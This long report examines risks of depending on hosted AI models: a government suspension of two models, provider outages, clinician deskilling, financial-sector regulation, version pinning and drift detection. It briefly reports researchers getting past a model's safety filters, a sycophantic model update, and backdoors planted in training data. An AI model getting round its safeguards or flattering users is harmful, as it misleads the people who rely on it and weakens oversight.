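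### The case for a power to recall

Unlike an outage, withdrawing a dangerous model may protect the public. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's network can help attackers as well as defenders, and a month's notice to customers would give attackers another month to use it. A provider can withdraw a hosted model from everyone in an evening, but it can't take back a model whose weights people have downloaded.

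Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that its use follows a transparent and fair process set out in law. Critics said the company had invited intervention by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying "They wrote the legal predicate themselves", in reference to Anthropic and the government's legal case.

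How much a recall protects people depends on what else attackers can use. If other available models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, as Anthropic's tests indicate, suspending Fable 5 did little to limit attackers. The government's better argument was that Amazon's researchers had found one way past the filters within three days, and officials could not know by Friday evening whether a broader one would follow. But the suspension also took the models away from defenders. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that it was hampering legitimate work, according to Baran.

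The government can exempt chosen organisations from a recall, as its approval of 26 June showed. If it had done so on 12 June, the American organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend critical infrastructure might not have lost it for two weeks. Exemptions would be harder to arrange for a widely used model, because the government would need to know which critical services depended on it. A provider that sells through application makers may not know that either.

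## How much harm could one provider's failure do in critical services?

A failure at one AI provider could kill people or stop payments if many critical services could not work without its models. Most documented uses are still advice, analysis or paperwork, which staff can do without for a few hours. Accounts of the 2026 outages describe lost work but no injuries. A model that keeps running but gives slightly wrong answers could do more harm than one that stops, because it can affect far more people before anyone notices.

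### The argument for severe harm

A critical service is one whose interruption or error can quickly endanger life, safety or the economy, such as emergency care, payments or power. The argument that a single provider could bring down many such services has four premises:

1. Critical services hand functions they can't do without to a hosted model.
2. Many of them use the same provider.
3. Their staff or older systems can no longer take over.
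4. The failure lasts longer than the services can wait.

If all four are true, many services lose something necessary at once and none can replace it in time. If one is false, the harm is smaller but may still be serious. For example, if only one hospital depends on the failed provider, it can send ambulances to neighbouring hospitals.

The argument applies to a model that stops responding. If a model gives wrong answers instead, staff may be able to take over, but they won't until they realise something is wrong.

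### What critical services use models for

The best figures come from finance. In October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British banks and markets, published their fourth survey of AI in finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that firms use AI widely but seldom let it act alone. About 80% have deployed AI agents but only 2% give them much autonomy, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Fewer than a tenth expect agents to execute trades within a year.

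UK financial firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, meaning especially important to the business (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That share was 16% in 2024, but the number of highly material systems has grown. Outside suppliers provide 53% of these systems, up from 35%. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all reported systems that are both highly material and supplied from outside, which is about 4%, compared with about 6% in 2024. The figures are self-reported, only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and "third-party AI" can include software unrelated to hosted language models.

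The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, came to a similar view in October 2025. It found that financial institutions made "apparently limited use" of generative AI for critical functions, according to QA Financial's *G20 finance body warns of deepening software risks*. That finding is more than a year old, and firms have adopted many more agents since.

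Hospitals also use AI to help detect disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials of systems that mark possible cancers on mammograms or growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. These are specialised image-recognition systems, and a doctor normally decides what to do about each mark. One system worked without a specialist and, in a trial with 900 diabetic patients, correctly identified 87.2% of those with a common eye disease. If it stopped for a day, some patients would have to come back for another eye test.

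Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly after President Trump's order in February 2026, which suggests that little of their urgent work depended on it or that another model could do the same job. The Pentagon probably depended on it more, since it gave itself six months to stop using Claude.

Much less is public about emergency call centres, airlines and power companies. A hosted model usually takes seconds to reply, which is too slow for the fastest parts of a power grid, such as the relays that disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. It could more plausibly forecast demand or summarise alarms for an operator. If an airline used one to rebook passengers, an outage would cause queues at the desk. An outage would be more worrying at an emergency call centre that used a model to translate or sort calls, because minutes matter in an emergency.

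### Advice and control

The harm from a failure depends more on whether the model advises people or controls a process than on the sector it works in. A doctor who loses access to an advisory model can still examine the patient, read the test results and decide without it. If a model controls a pump or releases payments, the process stops or continues on its last instruction until something else takes over.

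Losing an AI model's advice does harm only to the extent that the advice was helping. Sánchez found one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain, so an outage halfway through would hardly have changed the doctors' results. The model alone scored 92%. However, GPT-4 is several generations old, and doctors who get more out of today's models would lose more in an outage.

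A model meant only to advise can end up controlling decisions in practice without any change to the software. A clerk who approves 20 of its recommendations an hour could probably handle the same cases without it, only more slowly. If the number rises to 500, the clerk is still formally in charge but could not do the work alone. The bank might describe both arrangements as low autonomy in its survey answers.

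### How many critical services share a provider

Businesses in general share a few providers, but market shares don't show how many hospitals or power companies depend on each one. In British finance, three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网. That figure covers infrastructure, and banks' choice of AI models may be more or less concentrated.

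The FSB (2025) considers how critical the supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could replace the supplier. All three matter, because a supplier with 80% of the market can do little damage if its customers can replace it within minutes. The British survey suggests that replacement would often be hard. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they had built. For assurance, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A bank that doesn't know how a system reaches its answers will struggle to rebuild it or to check that a replacement behaves the same way.

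Firms expect the problem to grow. Wraight reported that about 40% of respondents now consider their critical dependence on outside suppliers a high or severe concern, and 63% expect it to be one within one to three years.

### What the outages have done so far

Claude, ChatGPT and Grok failed almost simultaneously on 3 September 2026. The first problems appeared at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, and the providers declared them fixed between 9:15 and 10:05, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and OpenAI blamed a routing error, but nobody has confirmed a common cause for all three, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

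The recorded consequences are modest. Duke University, whose staff and students use ChatGPT and the university's own AI services, logged the disruption in Duke IT's *AI* (2026). It first confirmed the OpenAI problem at 11:11 a.m. Eastern time and closed the incident at 2:33 p.m. Duke reported lost access and listed a help desk to call, but mentioned no damage to research or patient care. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian magazine article, said that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped. An analyst interviewed by ITPro listed lost revenue, delayed decisions and unhappy customers as possible effects of downtime, but gave no measurements from that day.

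This is decent evidence that a two- or three-hour outage of several leading providers does not yet cause an obvious disaster, but it is weaker evidence about smaller harms. If a doctor without the usual software overlooked a drug interaction that morning, the hospital might never connect the error to an outage in another state. To detect such harm, someone would have to compare patients treated during outages with similar patients treated on other days.

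The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was far more damaging because it crashed the computers on which organisations ran everything else. Two Canadian financial regulators put the losses at about $5.4 billion in a case study, according to Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. An outage of a hosted model usually takes away one function and leaves the computer, the records and the telephone working. AI outages could come closer to that scale if agents take over running the other software.

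### Can people still do the work themselves?

An organisation can lose its human fallback if its staff get worse at working without AI or if it no longer employs enough of them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the best-known evidence of lost skill, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool for finding growths, and afterwards used it only on some examination dates, chosen at random. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

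The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the tool arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

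Critics offered several explanations other than lost skill. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they had only changed their habits. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

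In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors with a reliable tool may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. That becomes dangerous if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, the study's authors described their work as hypothesis-generating.

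A newer trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
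| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after it stopped using the tool than before it started. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a moderate decline but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less certain because some of them did few examinations in the last phase.

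The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. If so, the Polish study is the better guide to an outage, which briefly interrupts regular use, while the Norwegian trial is more relevant to a long withdrawal.

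Even the Polish estimate implies limited harm from a short outage. A clinic doing 20 colonoscopies in a day without its AI tool would miss adenomas in about one patient it would otherwise have diagnosed. The same loss across a country, or over a year, would be serious.

During an outage, having too few staff may matter more than staff having lost skills. In a Swedish trial of mammogram screening with almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez describes, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If a screening programme cut its radiologists' hours by the same amount, it would need about 1.8 times its remaining hours whenever the AI stopped, even if nobody had lost any skill. Screening can wait a few days while the backlog clears, but an emergency department with the same shortage could not delay care.

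Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. The practice would keep skills fresh, and the records would show a hospital if those skills declined. Neither would supply the extra people needed for a long outage, so a hospital also has to test whether the staff on duty could handle the full workload without the AI.

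### How long a service can wait

The length of an outage means little without knowing how long the service can wait. The times below are rough illustrations.

| Function | How long it can wait | What could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a clinical note | Hours | The doctor |
| Reading a screening mammogram | Days | Radiologists |
| Ranking emergency patients by urgency | Minutes | A nurse |
| Checking a card payment for fraud | Seconds | Fixed rules in the bank's own software |
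| Disconnecting a faulty power line | A fraction of a second | Only equipment already on site |

Provider outages usually last an hour or two, which is a short delay for a mammogram but far too long for a card payment. Halving that time would make little difference to the functions that need the fastest responses, because their safety depends on having a backup that starts automatically.

A withdrawal is harder to wait out. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted long enough to delay almost any of these functions if no other model could perform them. But Anthropic's older models kept working, so the suspension did not show what would happen if a whole provider became unavailable for that long.

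### A triage tool that stops and one that goes wrong

Suppose 100 emergency departments use the same hosted model to help with triage, which means deciding which patients need treatment first. Each department sees 200 patients a day, and 10% of them are urgent. In the first case, the model is unavailable for two hours and nurses rank patients without it. They rank an extra 5% of urgent patients too low, compared with when they use the tool. In the second case, an update causes the tool to rank 2% of urgent patients too low. The fault lasts two weeks, and nurses catch half of the mistakes.

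| | Silent for two hours | Wrong for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients seen | 167 | 28,000 |
| Urgent patients ranked too low because of the fault | 8 | 280 |

The subtle fault in the bad update harms many more people than the outage. Even if the nurses misjudged every urgent patient during the two-hour outage, the total would be 167, compared with 280 for the update. If they misjudged 5%, as assumed, the outage would have to last almost three days to do as much harm.

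The subtle fault would also be hard to notice. After the nurses' corrections, it would affect about one urgent patient every five days in each department, so a doctor there would probably blame a busy shift. Two weeks is a realistic duration for such a fault, since some documented regressions have lasted longer.

Nurses might catch fewer than half of the mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Sánchez describes experiments in which people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors with training in AI. Sánchez treats this evidence as preliminary because the studies were small or had other design weaknesses. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Allan Tucker of Brunel University suggests that agreeing with the AI can feel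 safer to doctors, because a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision.

Hospitals have also used a weak model without detecting the problem in routine use. When researchers independently tested a sepsis-warning model already in use, it had an area under the curve of 0.63, according to Sánchez. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the one with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

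If a tool controls a process, an outage could do more harm than slightly worse output. If ambulances could not leave until a model assigned them, a two-hour outage might kill people, while a slightly worse choice of ambulance might delay help for each patient by only a minute. A call centre can avoid the worst of this harm by letting dispatchers assign ambulances themselves as soon as the model fails to respond.

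### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators have gone further than most in treating dependence on a technology supplier as a risk to the public. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other listed types of financial firms to manage the risks from their technology suppliers, test their systems and report incidents. Firms keep these duties even when regulators also supervise the supplier directly, as PwC Legal explains.

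The EU's supervisors used registers of financial firms' technology contracts to choose the first critical providers for supervision, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* counts 19, most of them large cloud and platform companies such as AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and SAP. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that first list, which the supervisors are due to update every year.

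The supervisors published the list on 18 November 2025, the day of the networking failure that blocked OpenAI's websites. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) argues that outages like those that day show how much firms depend on companies outside the list. Supervisors might indirectly oversee some of these companies by examining how the listed providers manage their subcontractors. By the same reasoning, supervisors might have some influence over a model that a bank buys through AWS, but less over one it buys directly from Anthropic.

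Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" when thousands of firms share providers. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the regulators can demand information from these suppliers, assess their resilience and make rules for them. The rules cover areas such as governance, supply chains and cybersecurity.

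The Treasury designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle as critical third parties from 13 July 2026. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). None of the nine mainly makes AI models. Google and Microsoft make some, but the Treasury chose them as cloud providers, and oversight covers only the services on which the financial system depends.

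Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted faster action, and in January it called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that, after the July designations, the committee said specific AI firms might also need to be designated as their use in finance grows. The Bank of England rejected the committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and Breeden (2026) said in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was acting proactively.

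Regulators have a reasonable case for holding back, because the Treasury wants to designate only the most systemic services and the survey suggests that few firms yet give AI much independence in important work. But the first designations came 18 months after the regime's rules took effect in January 2025. If regulators wait until banks can't operate without a model, supervision may begin a year or more too late.

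The FSB can't impose rules, but its chair, Andrew Bailey, has asked financial institutions to make sure they can respond to disruption and recover from it. His letter, which the FSB (2026) described in August, also called for resilience among critical outside providers. It was mainly about the cyber risks of new AI models, but a bank that has practised recovering from an attack should also cope better with an outage.

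Hospitals, airlines and power companies aren't financial firms, so DORA's register of contracts doesn't cover them. Many of them fall under another EU law, the NIS2 directive, which requires essential organisations to manage supply-chain risks and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

### Who has to report a failure?

AI laws mostly require companies to report dangerous incidents, not unreliable service. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents". These include tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model, if either hurts someone. An ordinary outage or a drop in quality does not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's, at 72 hours, but also targets serious safety incidents.

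The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A two-hour outage would therefore count only if it led to harm of that kind.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's regulation of AI.

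The duty to report an ordinary failure therefore falls mainly on regulated customers. If a hosted model's failure stopped an EU bank's payments, the bank would have to report a major incident even if the provider had no such duty, and the bank might know little about the cause. Regulators are less likely to hear about a regression, because the bank has to notice it first.

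## Does pinning a model version protect against bad updates?

Pinning a model version protects a customer from unannounced changes to the model's weights. The provider can still change the software and filters around the weights, and pinning works only until the provider retires the version, often a year or so after release. Until then, the customer can test a newer version and choose when to switch.

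### How a request selects a version

Every API request names a model. The name may be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version, or the name of a pinned version, which should always refer to the same version. An application maker that asks for `claude-opus-4-5` gets the newest dated release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. If it asks for `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` in an otherwise identical request, it always gets the version dated 1 November 2025.

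According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, some older models have undated names that are aliases, but from the 4.6 generation onwards undated names are pinned versions.

| Name in the request | What answers | Can the provider redirect it? |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-opus-4-5` | Newest dated release of Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` | Version dated 1 November 2025 | No |
| `claude-opus-5-5` | One fixed release of Opus 5.5 | No |
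| `gpt-realtime-mini` | Release of 15 December 2025, since January 2026 | Yes |
| `chat-latest` | Latest model in ChatGPT | Yes, regularly |
| `gpt-6-astra` | GPT-6 Astra | Unclear, as OpenAI lists no dated version |

OpenAI introduced `chat-latest` in May 2026 and had updated it four times by 7 October, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. It moved the name `gpt-realtime-mini` to a new release about a month after publishing that release, and told customers which dated name to use for the old one. Anthropic moved its aliases faster, typically within a week of a new release, according to a 2025 version of its *Models overview*.

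OpenAI said in a 2023 blog post that it offers pinned versions because most measurements improve with a new model, but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse" (quoted in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on its developer forum). The changes can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

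### What can change behind a pinned name

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. It reserves the right to change the infrastructure, including the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which chooses each word from the model's probabilities. It warns that such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

OpenAI's changelog lists several changes to models whose names stayed the same, although its reference page for *GPT-6 Astra* describes fixed versions as a way to make sure that "performance and behavior remain consistent".

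| Part of the service | Does a pin fix it? | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise | A new release gets a new name |
| Hardware and inference software | No | OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 with the same weights |
| Numerical precision | Only if the provider promises it | A host stores the weights with fewer digits to save money |
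| Filters | No | Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a stricter filter |
| Routing | No | Requests go to wrongly configured servers |
| Prompts and settings in a finished product | No | Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its answers short |
| Accepted request settings | No, these depend on the API version | Anthropic removed the `temperature` setting from its October 2026 API version |

Hardware and inference software can affect an answer because computers round numbers. A different chip, or a different mix of customers' requests in the same batch, can slightly alter the calculated probabilities. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which one the model writes, and that word affects the rest of the answer.

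Lower numerical precision means more rounding. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared endpoints that offered the same model at different precisions and tried to tell them apart from their text alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 1.00 for one Qwen model, 0.85 for a Llama model and 0.67 for a DeepSeek model. Each endpoint belonged to a different provider, so other software differences may explain part of the result.

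Such changes can be improvements. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images since their release three days earlier. Customers got the fix under the same model name, and OpenAI advised those who send images to rerun their tests.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found them, and that at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Pinning Sonnet 4 would not have helped, because the fault was not in the model's weights.

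A provider may replace the model behind an exact name. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Six days earlier it had redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1. Together AI listed both changes in its public changelog, but an unmonitored application would have started getting answers from another model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls this "product drift", as opposed to "version drift", in which the model stays the same but the provider changes how it is delivered. In either case, the customer keeps using the same name and nothing in the response reveals the change.

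### What researchers have found by testing APIs

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that the model had lost much of its ability.

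But every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Neither version was much good at the task, and the test made a change in the default answer look like a collapse in ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-primes and found that accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version.

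A similar problem affected the coding test. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, so the test counted the code as not runnable. A programmer could easily delete the marks, but software that ran the answer automatically would have failed. An update can therefore break a customer's software even when the model is as capable as before.

The study compared two versions that OpenAI openly described as different, so it showed why customers might want to pin a version but not whether a pinned version stays the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) addressed that question more directly in *Model Equality Testing*, which compared answers from companies hosting Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta published. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. The test could not show whether a host had lowered the precision, changed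 a setting or used another model.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test that is cheap enough to run every hour. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the method used by Gao and colleagues.

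They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included a pinned version of GPT-4o. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise for those models, although a test of the first token could miss changes that appear only later in an answer. Two of the hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details of suspected changes, and Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

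Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned these probabilities. Their 2026 method, B3IT, needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied, since even a small change to the model will usually break the tie. They monitored 53 endpoints with it for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, including the Mistral replacement at Together AI. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate, but the endpoints were different and most of the changes have not been independently confirmed.

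These methods are of little use for checking the newest leading models. B3IT works best when the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, is zero. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return probabilities or let customers change the temperature, and Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from its latest API version.

Two newer tests are meant to show whether a provider has swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines the text for signs that a provider is secretly answering 10% of requests with a cheaper model. It caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% at each of 26 honest endpoints. *AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests can produce false alarms when an honest provider adds a system prompt. It therefore compares which tools models use, and it detected a different model in all 630 pairs tested.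 Neither test measures the quality of the output, so a customer still has to check the clinical notes to find out whether they have got worse.

### Normal variation and real change

Even a model that hasn't changed can give different answers to the same question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated thousands of identical prompts days or weeks apart. Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 98.8%, but GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6%. Luna matched its earlier answers no more often after about three days than after two weeks, and its average position barely changed. This looks more like constant randomness than gradual change, though the three-day comparison used only 126 prompts.

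*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found the same problem in models that grade other models' answers. When the researchers reran the grading with two pinned versions of Claude Sonnet, one changed its verdict on 5.2% of the items and the other on 14.7%. A customer who sees a few different answers after an infrastructure update therefore can't conclude that the update caused them.

Small experiments can also mislead. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect found with a pinned version of GPT-4o in May 2026 had disappeared by June. The researchers ran the experiment eight times in each month and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. It may have, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce an effect of exactly zero in all eight June runs. The hourly monitoring in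 2025 found no change in the same version, though it ended months before this experiment.

### How many tests does a customer need?

A customer can run a regression test, which compares the old and new versions on a fixed set of tasks from its own work. Suppose that a note-taking application gets 90% of notes fully right and the maker wants to detect a fall to 87%. The formula used earlier for Claude Code's 3% drop, again with an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, gives the number of notes needed from each version:

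n = 7.84 × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13] / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

If a doctor takes five minutes to check a note, checking 1,770 notes from each version takes 295 hours, or about 37 working days.

A pin can make this much cheaper. While both versions are available, the application maker can run them on the same consultations and count only the cases where the results differ. Let w be the share of notes that were right and are now wrong, and r the share that were wrong and are now right. The number of consultations needed is roughly

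n = 7.84 × [w + r − (w − r)²] / (w − r)²

If w is 5% and r is 2%, the net fall is still three percentage points, but n is only about 600, so the doctor needs 100 hours instead of 295. Randomness reduces this saving. If it adds three percentage points to both w and r, n rises to about 1,120.

A customer using an alias may lose this option when the provider points the alias to a new version, unless the old version is still available under another name. The customer can still compare new answers with saved ones, but only for consultations it tested before the change.

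Rare mistakes remain hard to find. If a new version leaves an allergy out of one note in 1,000, 1,770 notes will contain about two such omissions. An application maker can improve its chances of finding them by adding many test consultations in which the patient mentions an allergy.

Running the full test every month to catch infrastructure changes would be expensive and would produce false alarms. At the 5% level, 12 tests of an unchanged model have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Where a cheap change detector works, it makes more sense to run it hourly and have doctors check notes only when it finds a change.

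### The costs of staying on an old version

A customer that pins a model version keeps its faults as well as its strengths. Suppose the old version omits an allergy from two in every 1,000 notes and the new version from one. A hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day and waits 60 days to switch will have about 60 more omissions than if it had switched at once. If the error rates were reversed, waiting would prevent about 60 omissions.

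It is hard to predict whether a new version will be better or worse. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined successive releases of open-weight chat models on tests related to trust. In 40 comparisons between one release and the next, scores changed by eight percentage points on average, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. Hosted models may improve more consistently, but the result still gives customers good reason to test each new version on their own tasks.

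Pinning also postpones the work of moving to a new version. A customer that stays with GPT-5 until it shuts down on 11 December 2026 must then move to a model several releases newer, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol. The move may require changes to the customer's application. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejects some settings that earlier models accepted and requires applications that use tools to send their requests through a different interface.

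### How much notice customers get before a version retires

Providers retire old versions to free up capacity for new ones, and their notice periods differ widely.

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general models | 6 months | GPT-5, 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2, 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
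| OpenAI, previews | May be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview, 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, public models | 60 days | Opus 4.5, 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

OpenAI allows itself to retire models on shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October, it gave three months' notice that it would retire its remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. These appear to be general models, which normally get longer notice, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period in its list of retirements.

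Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each current model an earliest retirement date, one year after its release. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name, and Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates. Other hosting companies may give less notice. DigitalOcean, for example, normally emails customers 14 days before it retires a model.

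Sixty days contain about 43 working days, so one doctor checking notes full time could finish the 295-hour test above, leaving almost no time to fix any problem it revealed. The provider sends the notice to its direct customers, so a hospital may not hear about it unless the application maker passes it on.

Customers can also find shutdown notices confusing. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a company using a dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether OpenAI would shut down only that version or the alias as well. OpenAI's list shows that both will shut down on the same day.

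When a provider retires a version, every request that still names it fails. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026. Make, a service that businesses use to connect applications into automated workflows, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using either model would stop working until they chose another. A business that had set up a workflow a year earlier and forgotten about it would probably have learned of the retirement when the workflow failed.

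People also object to losing a model they like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI later gave API customers about three months to stop using `chatgpt-4o-latest`, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

### Which failures does a pin prevent?

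Of the four ways that depending on a hosted model can fail, pinning a version mainly protects against worse answers, and only when new weights cause them. Among the regressions that companies explained in 2025 and 2026, pinning could have blocked the sycophantic GPT-4o update if ChatGPT had let users choose a fixed version. It would not have blocked the three changes to Claude Code or the return of Grok's obsolete instructions, because none involved new weights.

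Pinning a model version doesn't protect against outages, because the pinned version uses the same login, routing and data centres as every other version. It gives slightly more protection against compromise. If an attacker plants a backdoor in a new model's training data, customers on the old version avoid it until they switch, but an attacker who controls the serving software can alter the answers of any version.

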